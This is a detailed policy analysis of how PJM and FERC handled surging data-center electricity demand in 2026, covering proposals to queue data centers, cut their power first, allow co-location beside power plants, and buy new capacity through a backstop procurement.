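In June, FERC opened its own case on how PJM handles large customers. It preliminarily found that PJM's tariff appeared unjust and unreasonable because it lacked clear rules for studying these customers' requests. FERC claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators study requests for transmission service, including whether they can provide it. It left retail sales and data center siting to the states and said it didn't need to settle the other jurisdictional questions yet.

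This helps Bowring's case for making data centers wait for transmission lines more than for making them wait for power plants. PJM would have a good argument for delaying a data center until the lines could serve it. But the studies FERC proposes, which it wants PJM or the utilities to finish within 60 to 90 days, cover only the transmission system, so a data center could pass one without a new power plant to supply it.

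FERC was also worried about generation and gave PJM 30 days to report on its plans. PJM responded with its *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026). On 31 July, PJM's board again chose not to create a queue. PJM (2026) proposed an interim service for new large customers without enough supply of their own and left their connection to the grid for other proceedings. In October, FERC rejected the plan to cut these customers' power first. In November 2026, PJM proposed studying large customers and power plants together, which is closer to a queue but does not in itself make a customer wait for a plant.

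### What a pause would do to the risk

The best evidence comes from Synapse's study for Pennsylvania, in which PJM met its planning standard in 2030 only if developers built no data centers after 2026. With a strict queue, PJM would aim to meet the same standard by admitting only as many data centers as its capacity could support. Meeting it would cut the number of shortage days by about five-sixths from the study's reference scenario.

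A queue would also make PJM less dependent on its forecasts. If PJM connected data centers only as capacity became available, an inflated forecast would do less harm, and it would not matter if projects that nobody was going to build had to wait.

The queue's effect by 2028 depends on which customers it covers. PJM's forecast for the next few years includes only firm projects, so a queue that exempted those projects would remove almost none of the 7.3 gigawatts and would mainly reduce the risk from 2030 onward. To make much difference sooner, PJM would have to delay customers who had already signed contracts and perhaps finished their buildings. FERC seems unlikely to allow that, since it told PJM in its June order to minimize disruption to existing commercial arrangements.

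If PJM held back the full 7.3 gigawatts, it would have just enough power in the summer of 2028 to get through a repeat of 2 July 2026, instead of being about 7 gigawatts short. It would still have to cut off customers if plants failed at the rate they did in Winter Storm Elliott. A queue also wouldn't prevent local failures like the one near Baltimore in 2025.

### Who would bear the cost

Without a queue, PJM's existing customers bear much of the extra blackout risk. They also pay higher capacity prices, which the monitor blames largely on data centers. A queue would move much of this burden to data center developers, who would have to wait or pay for new plants, and to the people and companies that use their services. Plant owners would lose some of the income they get from scarcity. Utilities would earn less from building lines and substations, and for some the loss could be large. AES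 Ohio told FERC it expected more than 6.3 gigawatts of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak demand.

Some of the risk would also move to other regions. If developers built in MISO's territory instead, MISO would have less power to sell PJM during a freeze. Developers who stayed and built their own gas plants would compete with other buyers for scarce turbines. PJM's customers would still be safer than if all the new data centers connected without new supply, but by less than the 7.3 gigawatts suggests.

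## Could data centers be cut off first?

PJM could connect new data centers at once, rather than making them wait for power plants, if they agree to give up power first when supply runs short. PJM's board chose this approach twice in 2026. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October, so as of December PJM has no rule that requires data centers to lose power before homes do. A voluntary version for data centers built beside power plants has had more success.

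### The 2025 proposal

In August 2025, PJM began fast-track talks with its members about large new customers and suggested a category called "non-capacity-backed load". PJM would not buy capacity for data centers in this category or charge them for it. In return, PJM could cut their power before anyone else's. PJM hoped data centers would volunteer, but it would have assigned some to the category if too few did.

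Capacity protects customers against power shortages. A customer that can do without it leaves about 940 megawatts of capacity for others for every 1,000 megawatts of its peak demand.

The Data Center Coalition and several large technology companies objected mainly to the compulsory part of the plan. They argued that PJM was singling out one kind of customer and had no authority to decide what service a retail customer receives. The plan also left developers unable to tell lenders how many hours a year a building might go without grid power. PJM dropped the compulsory part that autumn, but both legal objections reappeared a year later in FERC's decision.

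In November 2025, PJM's members held an advisory vote on 12 proposals, which ranged from voluntary schemes to the market monitor's queue. Each needed two-thirds support, and none passed. Each of the five blocs has one vote, which it can split, so passing took about 3.3 of the five votes. Two firmly opposed blocs can therefore block any plan.

### The board's plan

The board announced its own package on 16 January 2026. According to RTO Insider, large customers would have to bring their own capacity or accept cuts when PJM asked for them. The package revived mandatory cuts, but only for customers that didn't add supply.

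PJM called the idea "connect and manage" and spent the spring working out the details with its members. In PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), dated 27 July, the board renamed it the Interim Resource Adequacy Service because the plan did not deal with connecting customers to the grid. The board reasoned that new customers who bring too little supply "should not impair the reliability of existing customers".

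PJM sent the plan to FERC on 13 August. It covered sites with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts that entered service after 1 June 2027, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (2026). In some layouts, PJM would have counted affiliated buildings within a mile as part of the same site. Otherwise a developer could have escaped the rule by splitting a 90-megawatt campus in two.

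A data center could earn a full or partial exemption from early cuts by bringing new capacity. If a 1,000-megawatt data center brought enough to cover 600 megawatts of its demand, only the other 400 would be subject to early cuts. A data center could contract with several plants, and several data centers could share one plant, as long as nobody counted the same megawatt twice.

PJM said the supply had to be "new and not repackaged", so buying the output of an old nuclear plant would not have counted. The owner of the new supply also generally had to offer it in PJM's capacity auctions for ten years in a row and accept whatever price resulted, so a developer couldn't win the exemption with a new plant and then withdraw it after a year.

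Few developers could have met these terms by June 2027, given how long new plants take to build. Many data centers would have started under the interim service and left it once their plants were running.

### Who would have lost power, and in what order

When supply ran short, PJM would have acted in this order:

1. Run the available power plants and call on customers who cut their use in response to prices.
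2. Cut exports and other deliveries that have no firm right to the transmission lines.
3. Cut large new customers that had not brought enough capacity.
4. Call on ordinary demand response customers.
5. Move on to the emergency steps that can end in a rolling blackout.

Christopher Pilong, PJM's senior director of operations planning, told FERC that the third step would come "prior to impacting existing customers". PJM would have cut power to the data centers only when conditions on the day required it, not on a schedule.

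Under this order, data centers would have lost grid power on some days when nobody faced a blackout. On 2 July 2026, ordinary demand response covered the gap. If the interim service had been in force, PJM would have turned to uncovered data centers before demand response customers, leaving more demand response for the evening, when several plants had failed.

There is a reasonable case for swapping the third and fourth steps, so that demand response customers are called on before data centers are cut off. These customers have already agreed to cut their use in return for payment, and calling them first would have spared the data centers many interruptions. But these data centers would have brought less supply than they needed, and PJM wanted to keep demand response in reserve.

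PJM also proposed to pay data centers for cutting their power use. The rate could not exceed half the penalty that power plants owe when they fail to deliver in an emergency, a level FERC had already accepted for some demand response. Data centers could take less or waive payment. Utilities would have run the program, and state authorities would have decided which customers paid for it.

The filing would also have changed the capacity auction. Starting with 2029/30, PJM would not have bought capacity for new large customers' demand that exceeded the 2028/29 forecast and was not matched by new capacity. Existing customers would then not have paid higher prices because of that demand. The change would have made the shortage look smaller without adding a power plant, which would have been justified only if PJM could cut power to those customers when needed.

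### How much it would have helped

The effect in 2028 would have depended on the cutoff date. PJM forecasts that its summer peak will grow by about 6 gigawatts between 2027 and 2028. Even if all of that growth came from uncovered data centers that opened after 1 June 2027, PJM could have cut only about 6 gigawatts. A repeat of 2 July 2026 would leave PJM about 7 gigawatts short in 2028 after demand response.

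The interim service could therefore have closed most of that gap, but probably not all of it. Some of the growth will come from sites that open before the cutoff and fill up with computers afterward, and the rule probably would not have applied to them. PJM might have covered the rest by running backup generators at older data centers and lowering voltage. If plants failed at the rate they did in Winter Storm Elliott, PJM would have had to cut off other customers as well.

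The service would have become more useful over time if data centers kept coming online faster than power plants. Unlike a fixed amount of demand response, the demand that PJM could cut would have grown along with the shortage.

### Why FERC rejected it

On 9 October 2026, FERC rejected the interim service and the rules on bringing new capacity. Its objections concerned state authority and possible discrimination, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

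States regulate retail electricity sales, and most data centers are retail customers because they buy from a local utility or another retail supplier. FERC found that PJM's plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed" (quoted in Gayed, 2026, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*).

PJM had tried to avoid this problem in its plan by requiring utilities to carry out the service and leaving questions of retail payment to the states. But PJM's rule, not a state's, would still have determined which customers lost power first. The state commissions had made much the same argument against the monitor's queue ten months earlier.

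The other objection was about fairness. Federal law allows different treatment of customers if the applicant shows a good reason for it. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, the ruling found that PJM's proposals either appeared to be outside FERC's jurisdiction or had not been shown to be reasonable and free of undue discrimination.

The cutoff date would have treated identical data centers differently. Suppose two open side by side, one in May 2027 and the other in July. Both add the same amount to peak demand, and neither brings a power plant. PJM would have cut off the second one early and treated the first like a hospital or a house. PJM could reply that it has to set a cutoff somewhere, and that customers who arrive after a warning can plan for it. That is a reasonable defense, but it would have been stronger if the rule had also covered large customers that had connected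 recently.

FERC accepted PJM's large-load definition and registry, both effective 12 October. The definition uses the 50-megawatt threshold that FERC (2026) suggested in its June order to PJM. The registry gives PJM no new power to disconnect large customers.

### Could the states do it?

The ruling leaves room for states to set the order in which customers lose power. Texas has already done so with a 2025 law that requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency before it cuts off other customers. This is easier for Texas because its main grid lies within one state and mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction.

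Each state in PJM's territory would have to act separately to have data centers cut off first. Utilities already choose which circuits to cut in an emergency, so a state could order them to start with large data centers. This should be practical because the largest sites usually have their own high-voltage connections, so a utility can disconnect one without cutting power to a neighborhood.

A state rule of this kind would apply later in an emergency than PJM's would have, so data centers would be cut much less often. Utilities shed demand at PJM's last emergency step, after demand response. A state rule would also protect residents unevenly. Each zone has to make its own share of the cuts, so a state with strict rules but few data centers would still have to cut mostly homes and ordinary businesses.

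### What PJM filed in November

PJM submitted an amended version of its backstop purchase on 29 October and addressed data centers in a separate filing on 16 November. Under the plan in that filing, called Fast Energization, PJM would study power plants and large customers together, which would halve the time the studies take. PJM (2026) says the plan would also create new transmission services for large customers that can limit their use of the grid, including an interim service while the necessary lines are being built.

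That interim service would let a data center connect before the utility had finished upgrading the network, as long as it accepted cuts until then. Once the upgrades were done, the data center could move to full service even if nobody had built a power plant to supply it. The rejected plan would have kept it exposed to early cuts until it had new capacity.

The November plan responds to FERC's order of 18 June, which told PJM and other grid operators to fix their rules for large customers. Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, reports that Commissioner David LaCerte warned at the time that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, calling this "not a threat, but … a statement of duty". Some of the other operators' November filings dealt with flexible demand and customers bringing their own capacity, so FERC will soon consider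 related ideas for other regions.

PJM asked FERC to rule within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. Even if FERC agrees, the new process won't start until late 2027, and the first projects won't finish it until 2029, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026). That is too late to help in the summers of 2027 and 2028.

### Data centers beside power plants

A developer can also build a data center next to a power plant that directly supplies most of its electricity, an arrangement called co-location. PJM's rules did not make clear what such a data center should pay for the grid it still relied on, or what would happen when the plant broke down. FERC opened a case on these questions in early 2025 and combined it with a complaint from Constellation, which owns many of the region's nuclear plants.

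FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), issued on 18 December, required PJM to offer three new kinds of transmission service. The next table compares them with ordinary service.

| Service | What the data center gets | When PJM can limit it | Charge for capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network service | Grid power for all its demand | In the same emergencies as other customers | Yes |
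| Interim service | Grid power until network upgrades are finished | Before an emergency | No |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed amount of grid power, reserved for at least a year | Above the fixed amount, at any time | Yes, for the fixed amount |
| Non-firm contract demand | Grid power when the lines have room | In emergencies or when the lines are full | No |

The interim service is the closest to PJM's rejected plan. Customers who choose it agree to power cuts ahead of an emergency and still pay the full network rate, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*. In return, they can connect sooner. Under the old rules, a large data center would probably have had to wait for every network upgrade it needed, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains.

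With firm contract demand, a 1,000-megawatt data center beside 900 megawatts of generation can buy just 100 megawatts of firm grid service, according to an example in Mondaq's *FERC Orders PJM to Revise Tariff to Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement*. The data center must have automatic equipment that stops it from drawing more from the grid, and it must be metered separately from the power plant, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

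This arrangement can expose the data center to many more interruptions than the rejected plan would have. At PJM's average rate of unplanned failures, 4.9 percent, the plant next door would be down for about 430 hours a year, not counting maintenance. During those hours the data center would have to run its own generators or cut its use by 90 percent, unless it also had interruptible grid service. Several smaller generators would be safer than one large one, because they are unlikely to fail together.

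FERC had a stronger legal basis here. It treated the interconnection of the power plant and the transmission service for the data center as federal matters, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* (2026). It declined to decide who has authority over connecting the data center itself. Also, the customer, or a supplier acting for it, chooses the interruptible service, whereas the rejected plan would have imposed cuts on retail customers who had asked for ordinary service.

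In June 2026, FERC largely upheld its decision, as National Law Review reports, and set the rates and terms for the three services. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026) describes one of those terms, an "anti-toggling" rule that stops customers from switching between firm and non-firm service to take advantage of the capacity market. Without the rule, a data center could give up firm service in years when capacity was expensive and return when it was cheap. PJM would then struggle to plan how much capacity to buy.

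FERC also found fault with PJM's rules on "netting", which let customers subtract the output of their own generators before PJM calculates what they owe. PJM designed these rules for small installations. A data center that nets out 900 megawatts looks like a small customer to PJM's planners, but it may suddenly need all 900 megawatts from the grid if its plant fails. FERC wants the limit on netting to depend on the customer's demand instead of the size of its generator, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

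Co-location eases the shortage mostly when the plant is new. If the 900 megawatts come from an existing nuclear plant, PJM has to plan for only 100 megawatts of extra demand, but it also loses about 855 megawatts of accredited capacity that used to serve everyone. The shortage is then roughly the same as if the data center had connected in the ordinary way. With a new plant, the data center takes little supply from other customers. The rejected plan required new supply, which the co-location services do not.

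### How many hours a year?

The demand response calls of July 2026 give a rough idea of how often PJM would have used the interim service. The calls on 2 July lasted ten hours from first to last. If those on 3 July lasted as long, a data center under the interim service would have lost grid power for up to 20 hours, or 0.23 percent of the year. A long winter emergency in the same year might raise the total to 60 hours, or 0.7 percent. If the shortage grew, the total would be higher by 2028.

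In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much constant new demand American grids could take on without exceeding their past seasonal peaks, if the new customers cut back in the busiest hours. Their estimate for PJM was about 18 gigawatts, assuming cuts equal to 0.5 percent of the new customers' yearly use.

Half a percent is equivalent to a complete shutdown for 44 hours. In the study, most cuts were partial, so they affected more hours, an average of 177 a year across the grids examined. Each cut typically lasted about two hours. In nearly 90% of the affected hours, the new customers could have kept at least half of their power.

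PJM can probably connect less than the study's 18 gigawatts now. The method compares demand with earlier peaks and assumes the grid can still meet them. It doesn't account for transmission bottlenecks or for a day like 2 July 2026, when several plants failed. The study is better evidence that the grid is rarely under real strain, which agrees with the count from July.

A data center that accepts interruptible service to connect two years sooner gains about 17,500 hours of operation and might lose 40 to 120 of them to cuts. This helps explain why some companies would choose such service even though the industry fought a compulsory version. A company that runs payment systems or hospital records would be less willing, because its customers may not tolerate any interruption.

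### Generators, batteries and shifted computing

A data center can keep running without grid power if it has another source, and it can also reduce the power it needs. In Phoenix in 2025, the startup Emerald AI used software to slow or postpone less urgent jobs on a cluster of 256 AI chips. This cut the cluster's power use by 25 percent for three hours while keeping the jobs within agreed performance limits. The same year, Google signed a contract with Indiana Michigan Power, a utility in PJM's territory, agreeing to reduce machine-learning work when electricity demand is high.

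Training an AI model is the easiest work to pause, because the operator can save the model's state and resume later. Answering users' questions is harder to delay, though a company with spare machines elsewhere can send the work to another region. That helps less when a heat wave covers half the country, and the extra work raises power use in the other region.

A trial on 256 chips is also weak evidence of how a campus with hundreds of thousands would perform, and a 25 percent cut for three hours is far less than the interim service might have required. If PJM told a 1,000-megawatt data center to stop drawing grid power for ten hours, the center would have to save or replace 10,000 megawatt-hours.

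| Method | Megawatt-hours saved or supplied | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting computing by 25% for three hours, as in Phoenix | 750 | 7.5% |
| A 1,000-megawatt battery that lasts four hours | 4,000 | 40% |
| Backup generators for the whole site, with enough fuel | 10,000 | 100% |

Most data centers already have batteries, but these are meant to keep the computers running only for the few minutes that backup generators need to start. A larger battery could cover a short evening peak, but the operator would have to recharge it overnight in case the heat wave or freeze continued the next day.

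Backup generators are therefore the most realistic way for data centers to keep running through a long cut, and many of them worked on 22 July 2026. After a routine transmission disturbance that day, the data centers that dropped off the grid switched to their own generators, according to PJM (2026). Its latest estimate of their demand is nearly 3.9 gigawatts, almost half of what all the data centers in PJM drew at the peak a year earlier, so a large share of them could evidently switch at short notice.

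Disconnecting data centers carelessly is risky, because the sudden loss of demand in the same event affected voltage and frequency across the eastern grid. PJM has since asked FERC to require data centers to stay connected through minor disturbances. If PJM wants them to disconnect deliberately, it will have to stagger the disconnections, perhaps a few hundred megawatts at a time.

Fuel for backup generators is a smaller problem over one day than over a week. A large diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so the 1,000-megawatt site would use about 700,000 gallons in ten hours, or about 80 tanker truckloads. Many sites store at least a day's supply. In a long freeze, they would need deliveries on icy roads while oil-burning power plants were also trying to refill their tanks.

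### The limits on pollution

Air pollution rules may limit data centers' use of backup generators more than the equipment does. Long-standing federal rules let an emergency generator run for as long as a real emergency lasts. They limit testing and maintenance to 100 hours a year, and at most 50 of those hours can go to other non-emergency uses, with tight restrictions on running for payment. State permits can be stricter.

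Fifty hours would seem enough for a year like 2026, but the restrictions on payment and on what counts as an emergency matter more than the number of hours. PJM's ordinary demand response program waits until its second call to use customers with emergency-only permits. The interim service would have cut off data centers before the first call. A site whose generators had only emergency permits might have lost grid power when it was not allowed to run them.

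The federal emergency orders of 2026 got around such limits, but they applied only when PJM had few or no other options left. A data center that expected earlier cuts would need cleaner generators with permits for regular use, or enough computing work that it could pause. Natural gas engines with pollution controls could meet this need, but they would cost more than diesels that rarely run and would depend on pipelines, which are least reliable in a freeze.

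## Can PJM buy new power plants outside its usual auction?

Making data centers wait or cutting their power first would ration the supply PJM already has. PJM also wants to add supply through its backstop purchase, which would offer developers contracts of up to 15 years. FERC accepted most of the plan in September 2026 but suspended it, and PJM now hopes to open bidding in March 2027. Few of the new plants could run before 2030.

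### The Statement of Principles

The White House and the governors of PJM's states asked for such a purchase two days after the Journal's article, in the National Energy Dominance Council's *Statement of Principles Regarding PJM* (2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed for the council, a White House body they lead. All 13 governors signed too, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability*. The signatures are dated 15 and 16 January.

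The signers urged PJM to hold a special auction by September 2026 and give the winning new plants 15 years of price certainty. Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center Demand* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the cost would go first to companies supplying new data centers that had neither obtained their own new capacity nor agreed to power cuts. The signers also wanted PJM to extend its auction price cap and to include data centers in its forecast only if they had made a verifiable commitment. They saw no need for PJM to consult its members further.

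The White House and governors also asked PJM to speed up its studies of new plants and give priority to the winners of the special auction. Mondaq's *White House and Governors Call for PJM Emergency Procurement Auction* describes 150 days per study as a goal, while the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Gov. Shapiro Secures Federal Support to Extend PJM Price Cap* calls it a firm deadline.

The Department of Energy's fact sheet *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026) put the value of the new plants at more than $15 billion. At $2,000 per kilowatt, $15 billion would buy 7.5 gigawatts of gas plants, or about 5.9 gigawatts of accredited capacity. This is close to the shortfall PJM had reported a month earlier. The department wanted data centers to pay for the plants "whether they show up and use the power or not" and promised that residents wouldn't pay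 "a dime".

PJM can't keep that promise, because states decide how utilities divide costs among their customers. The governors therefore pledged to use all their authority to make state utility commissions charge the new data centers. A pledge is weaker than a law, and Virginia's governor made his pledge only days before leaving office.

On 16 January, PJM's board ordered its staff to prepare a purchase outside the usual auction. PJM's existing rules provided for such a purchase only after three consecutive auctions had fallen short, and the board considered those rules too vague. PJM at first planned to take bids in March 2027. In April, FERC commissioners sharply criticized that date (Energy Central, 2026), and PJM replied that its lower demand forecast and stricter vetting of data centers justified the extra time. In May, PJM moved the purchase up to September. Paula Conboy, the board's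 chair, said that waiting presented "a heightened reliability risk" (Acharya, 2026, *PJM moves up ‘backstop’ reliability auction to September*).

### Why a one-year price may not finance a plant

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on a 1,000-megawatt gas plant. At the 9.5 percent discount rate PJM uses for new plants, recovering that money over 20 years takes about $227 million a year, on top of fuel, wages and taxes. With a rating of 79 percent, the plant can sell 790 megawatts of capacity, which earns $29 million a year at a price of $100 per megawatt per day, or $160 million at $555. The developer has to make up the difference by selling energy.

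An auction fixes the capacity price for only one of those 20 years, and PJM has held recent auctions too late for a new gas plant to be ready in time. PJM fell behind its three-year schedule after FERC ordered a delay during a dispute that began with a 2016 complaint. In a statement in FERC's *Docket No. ER26-1556-000* (2026), a commissioner describes the years since then as "a constant state of triage".

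Lenders also have to consider that a new plant might lower the price of capacity. According to the Department of Energy, capacity costs in PJM rose more than sevenfold over three auctions. If many developers respond by building plants, the shortage ends and the price falls just as those plants open.

Even with one-year prices, developers finished 5.3 gigawatts of gas plants in PJM in 2022 and 2023 without a backstop contract. But gas plants cost far less then, and a developer who now spends $2,000 per kilowatt has more to lose if prices drop.

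PJM's answer is a contract for differences. PJM's *Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026) gives the example of a plant that offers 100 megawatts at $400 per megawatt per day. The plant still sells its capacity in the ordinary auction. If the auction price is $300, the plant earns $30,000 a day there and customers add $10,000. If the price is $500, it earns $50,000 and pays $10,000 back. Either way it receives $40,000 a day, so a lender can plan on that income.

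The contract covers only capacity. PJM considered also guaranteeing energy income but decided this would be complicated and might weaken a plant's incentive to perform. The developer also bears the risk that PJM lowers the plant's rating. If the 1,000-megawatt gas plant's rating fell from 79 to 76 percent, the developer would lose about $4.4 million a year at a contract price of $400.

The contracts also all end in May 2043, no matter when a plant opens. A plant that opens in June 2028 would get the full 15 years, while one that opens in June 2032 would get 11. The later plant would need about $301 million a year, instead of $256 million, to recover the whole $2 billion within its contract. Eleven years may still satisfy many lenders, since most of the developers PJM surveyed in the spring wanted at least ten.

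A long contract moves much of the risk of building an unnecessary plant from the developer to customers, who would keep paying even if the expected data centers never opened.

### How PJM would set the target

PJM filed its plan with FERC on 31 July. The target for new supply started at the 6,831-megawatt shortfall from that month's auction, according to PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026). Private deals would reduce the target so that PJM didn't buy supply for the same data center twice. New supply in a utility's state-approved plan would also reduce it, as would data centers that signed up for demand response.

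To encourage private deals, PJM and Charles River Associates began matching data center companies with power plant developers. They invited both to apply by 21 July and expected to propose the first matches in August. One data center could contract with several plants, or several data centers with one plant, and the parties would negotiate their own terms. A developer who found no buyer could bid for a PJM contract instead, but could not withdraw that bid to take a private deal.

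A private contract could lower the target without adding any power in 2028. In PJM's June version of the plan, the data center had to open by 2028/29, but the plant supplying it could start as late as June 2032. If the two signed a contract for 400 megawatts of accredited capacity, PJM would buy 400 megawatts less, even though the data center might run for almost four years before the plant did. A data center that signed up for demand response would help sooner. It would have to remain available for power cuts through 2032/33 unless it contracted for new supply first.

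PJM also capped the reductions at each area's forecast growth in large loads. If one area had 500 megawatts of growth and 700 megawatts of new supply, the extra 200 megawatts would not reduce the target for any other area.

### Which plants qualify, and how PJM would choose

Bidders have to bring new capacity and start operating by 1 June 2032. They can build a plant or battery, expand an existing plant, or rebuild one that has closed. PJM excluded owners who only postpone a plant's retirement, and plants such as Eddystone that run under federal emergency orders. It also excluded plants that had already sold their capacity in an auction, because buying that capacity again wouldn't help fill the gap.

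New demand response qualifies in principle, and it could be ready years before a gas plant. But the companies that organize it must name their sites and show customer contracts for the full 15 years. Few factories or shops are likely to commit for that long, so PJM may get little demand response, the one resource that could help in 2028.

PJM would first check whether each project was realistic. Developers of plants and batteries would have to show control of the site, a construction schedule, plans for permits and financing, and proof that they had secured major equipment. Gas developers would also have to show evidence of pipeline arrangements. Requiring proof of equipment makes sense given the wait for turbines, but a plan to get permits is much weaker evidence than the permits themselves.

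PJM would then rank the remaining offers by the year they promised to deliver, and by cost within each year. To compare offers, it calculates a levelized cost:

- Levelized cost = present value of payments ÷ present value of capacity delivered

Both present values give less weight to later years. A cheap plant due in 2031 would lose to a more expensive one due in 2030. PJM would accept each offer in full or not at all, and would buy less than its target rather than exceed it.

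In June, PJM proposed rejecting every offer above $555 per megawatt per day. PJM's July plan, *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), instead applied that limit to the average price of accepted offers, so that expensive but useful projects could still be chosen. For example, PJM could accept 1,000 megawatts at $600 if it also accepted 1,000 at $500. At an average of $555, the full target would cost about $1.4 billion a year, before subtracting what the plants earned in the ordinary auction.

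### Who takes which risks

A winning developer would owe a penalty of 20 percent of the contract price for each day it starts late, unless grid upgrades alone caused the delay. After three years of delay, PJM would cancel the contract. Developers would have to post collateral to cover three years of penalties, or about $69 million for the 790-megawatt example at a price of $400 per megawatt-day. That is only 3.5 percent of what the plant costs to build, so a developer whose costs rise sharply might prefer to pay the penalty and abandon the project.

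An area with 20 percent of the forecast growth between 2026 and 2028 would take on 20 percent of the purchase for 15 years. Within each area, the cost would go to the utilities and other companies that sell power to customers. PJM wanted local distributors to assign those costs to the data centers responsible. If a distributor didn't, PJM would spread them over everyone in the area, including households.

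PJM acknowledged this weakness when it filed the plan, saying that success depended on states protecting retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Protecting them is harder if a data center never opens. Under the June version, the distributor could leave the cost with the original retail supplier or move it to another. If it did neither, the area's remaining customers would pay. To make the developer pay regardless, as the White House wanted, a state would need to require a binding commitment before the plant contract began.

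### What members wanted instead

PJM's members preferred a voluntary scheme. According to Babst Calland's *PJM’s Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026), a coalition's plan was the only one to win a supermajority.

PJM's board rejected the plan and had good reason to doubt that enough buyers would sign up. A new plant lowers the risk of blackouts for everyone on the grid, whoever pays for it, so each data center company would gain by letting its competitors pay. The members' preference for private contracts is also understandable, because a buyer that negotiates its own deal can choose the plant, the price and the length of the contract. PJM tried to accommodate both the board's doubts and the members' preference by running the matchmaking alongside the compulsory purchase.

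A more serious weakness is that PJM would choose plants from anywhere on its grid, without requiring them to be near the data centers. On 2 July 2026, a new plant in Illinois might have done little for Baltimore, Washington and Virginia, because the lines into that area were the bottleneck. PJM replied that it couldn't predict local needs 15 years ahead and that its regular transmission planning would deal with them. It also warned that data centers in areas without enough local supply could face a higher risk of losing power. That warning is fair to developers, who choose where to build, but their neighbors would share the risk.

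PJM also decided not to screen offers for market power, the ability of a large seller to push up prices. It argued that one high offer can't raise everyone's price when each winner receives only what it bid. This is true, but PJM also expects sellers to bid what they think others will charge rather than what their plants cost. Sellers know the price limit, and PJM gives an early start more weight than a low price, so a seller who can deliver before its competitors has little reason to bid low.

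States don't regulate the rates of some municipal utilities and cooperatives, which may have no way to pass the cost to a particular data center. The July plan let such a utility opt out if it documented the problem and had written support from the governor, the responsible regulator and the data center. Utilities with programs in state law to reduce peak demand could also opt out. PJM left out utilities that already supply their own capacity outside its auctions.

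### What FERC accepted and sent back

FERC ruled on 29 September, the day before bidding was due to open. According to Duwve (2026), it accepted the plan but suspended it for five months and ordered a paper hearing, in which the parties argue in writing. The hearing was to cover how costs are divided, the terms for utilities that leave PJM, and the collateral that retail suppliers must post. FERC encouraged PJM to avoid the hearing by filing a new proposal that addressed FERC's concerns.

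PJM postponed the bidding. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). The following week, the Department of Energy urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure they need (*Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026).

PJM filed its revised plan on 29 October. The next table, based on PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), shows how the plan changed.

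| Issue | July plan | October plan |
|---|---|---|
| Division of costs | By forecast growth from summer 2026 to summer 2028, using the January 2026 forecast | By growth in large loads, from the actual summer 2026 peak to the forecast for 2028/29 |
| Leaving PJM | A departing transmission owner pays its remaining charges in advance | A departing retail supplier stays responsible for its charges until the contracts end |
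| Retail suppliers' collateral | $1.5 million per megawatt | A lower uniform rate, with revised payment terms |

The new method divides costs according to the firm growth in large loads that local utilities will report shortly before the bidding. This should match costs to actual projects better than the January forecast did. But it also gives utilities a new reason to report low figures, because a utility that reports less firm growth will pay less, even if its data centers later arrive.

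The rules on leaving PJM matter because three governors have threatened to take their states out. Under the July plan, a utility with 1,000 megawatts of obligations at $400 per megawatt-day and ten years left would have owed about $1.5 billion to leave. PJM cited a 2008 FERC ruling that a departing utility must pay for capacity already bought for its customers. That principle is reasonable, but the sum looks excessive because the plants would still sell their capacity in PJM's auctions. If the auction price were $300, those sales would cover three-quarters of the $1.5 billion.

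By the same arithmetic, the original collateral looks high. With a contract price of $400 and an auction price of $300, a retail supplier would owe about $550,000 per megawatt over 15 years. PJM wanted $1.5 million per megawatt up front. A developer with the same contract would have posted less than $90,000 per megawatt. PJM did have to guard against a retail supplier going bankrupt, since its other members would have to cover the unpaid charges.

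Howland reported in November that the consulting firm ICF had concluded the revised plan reduces the risks for utilities. But municipal utilities and cooperatives lost their opt-out, and utilities that want to opt out through programs to reduce peak demand must now plan them for at least five years.

PJM intends to accept bids from 1 to 28 March 2027, set the final target on 28 April and announce the winners on 10 May. In early December 2026, FERC still appeared not to have ruled on the revised plan. It normally has 60 days to act on such a filing, so its decision would be due in late December.

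### The cost and benefit of waiting

The purchase is again scheduled for the month PJM originally chose, and PJM's case for taking longer looks stronger than it did in April. Since July, utilities have lowered their forecasts so much that the purchase target might fall to about 630 megawatts. If PJM had bought the full 6,831 megawatts in the autumn, it could have tied customers to long contracts based on an outdated estimate of the shortage.

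The plants could still have been useful. PJM's June paper projected a shortfall of 50 to 60 gigawatts within a decade, and the original purchase would have filled only about an eighth of it. If utilities have only delayed their data centers, a small target in 2027 may leave PJM looking for the same plants a few years later, perhaps at higher prices.

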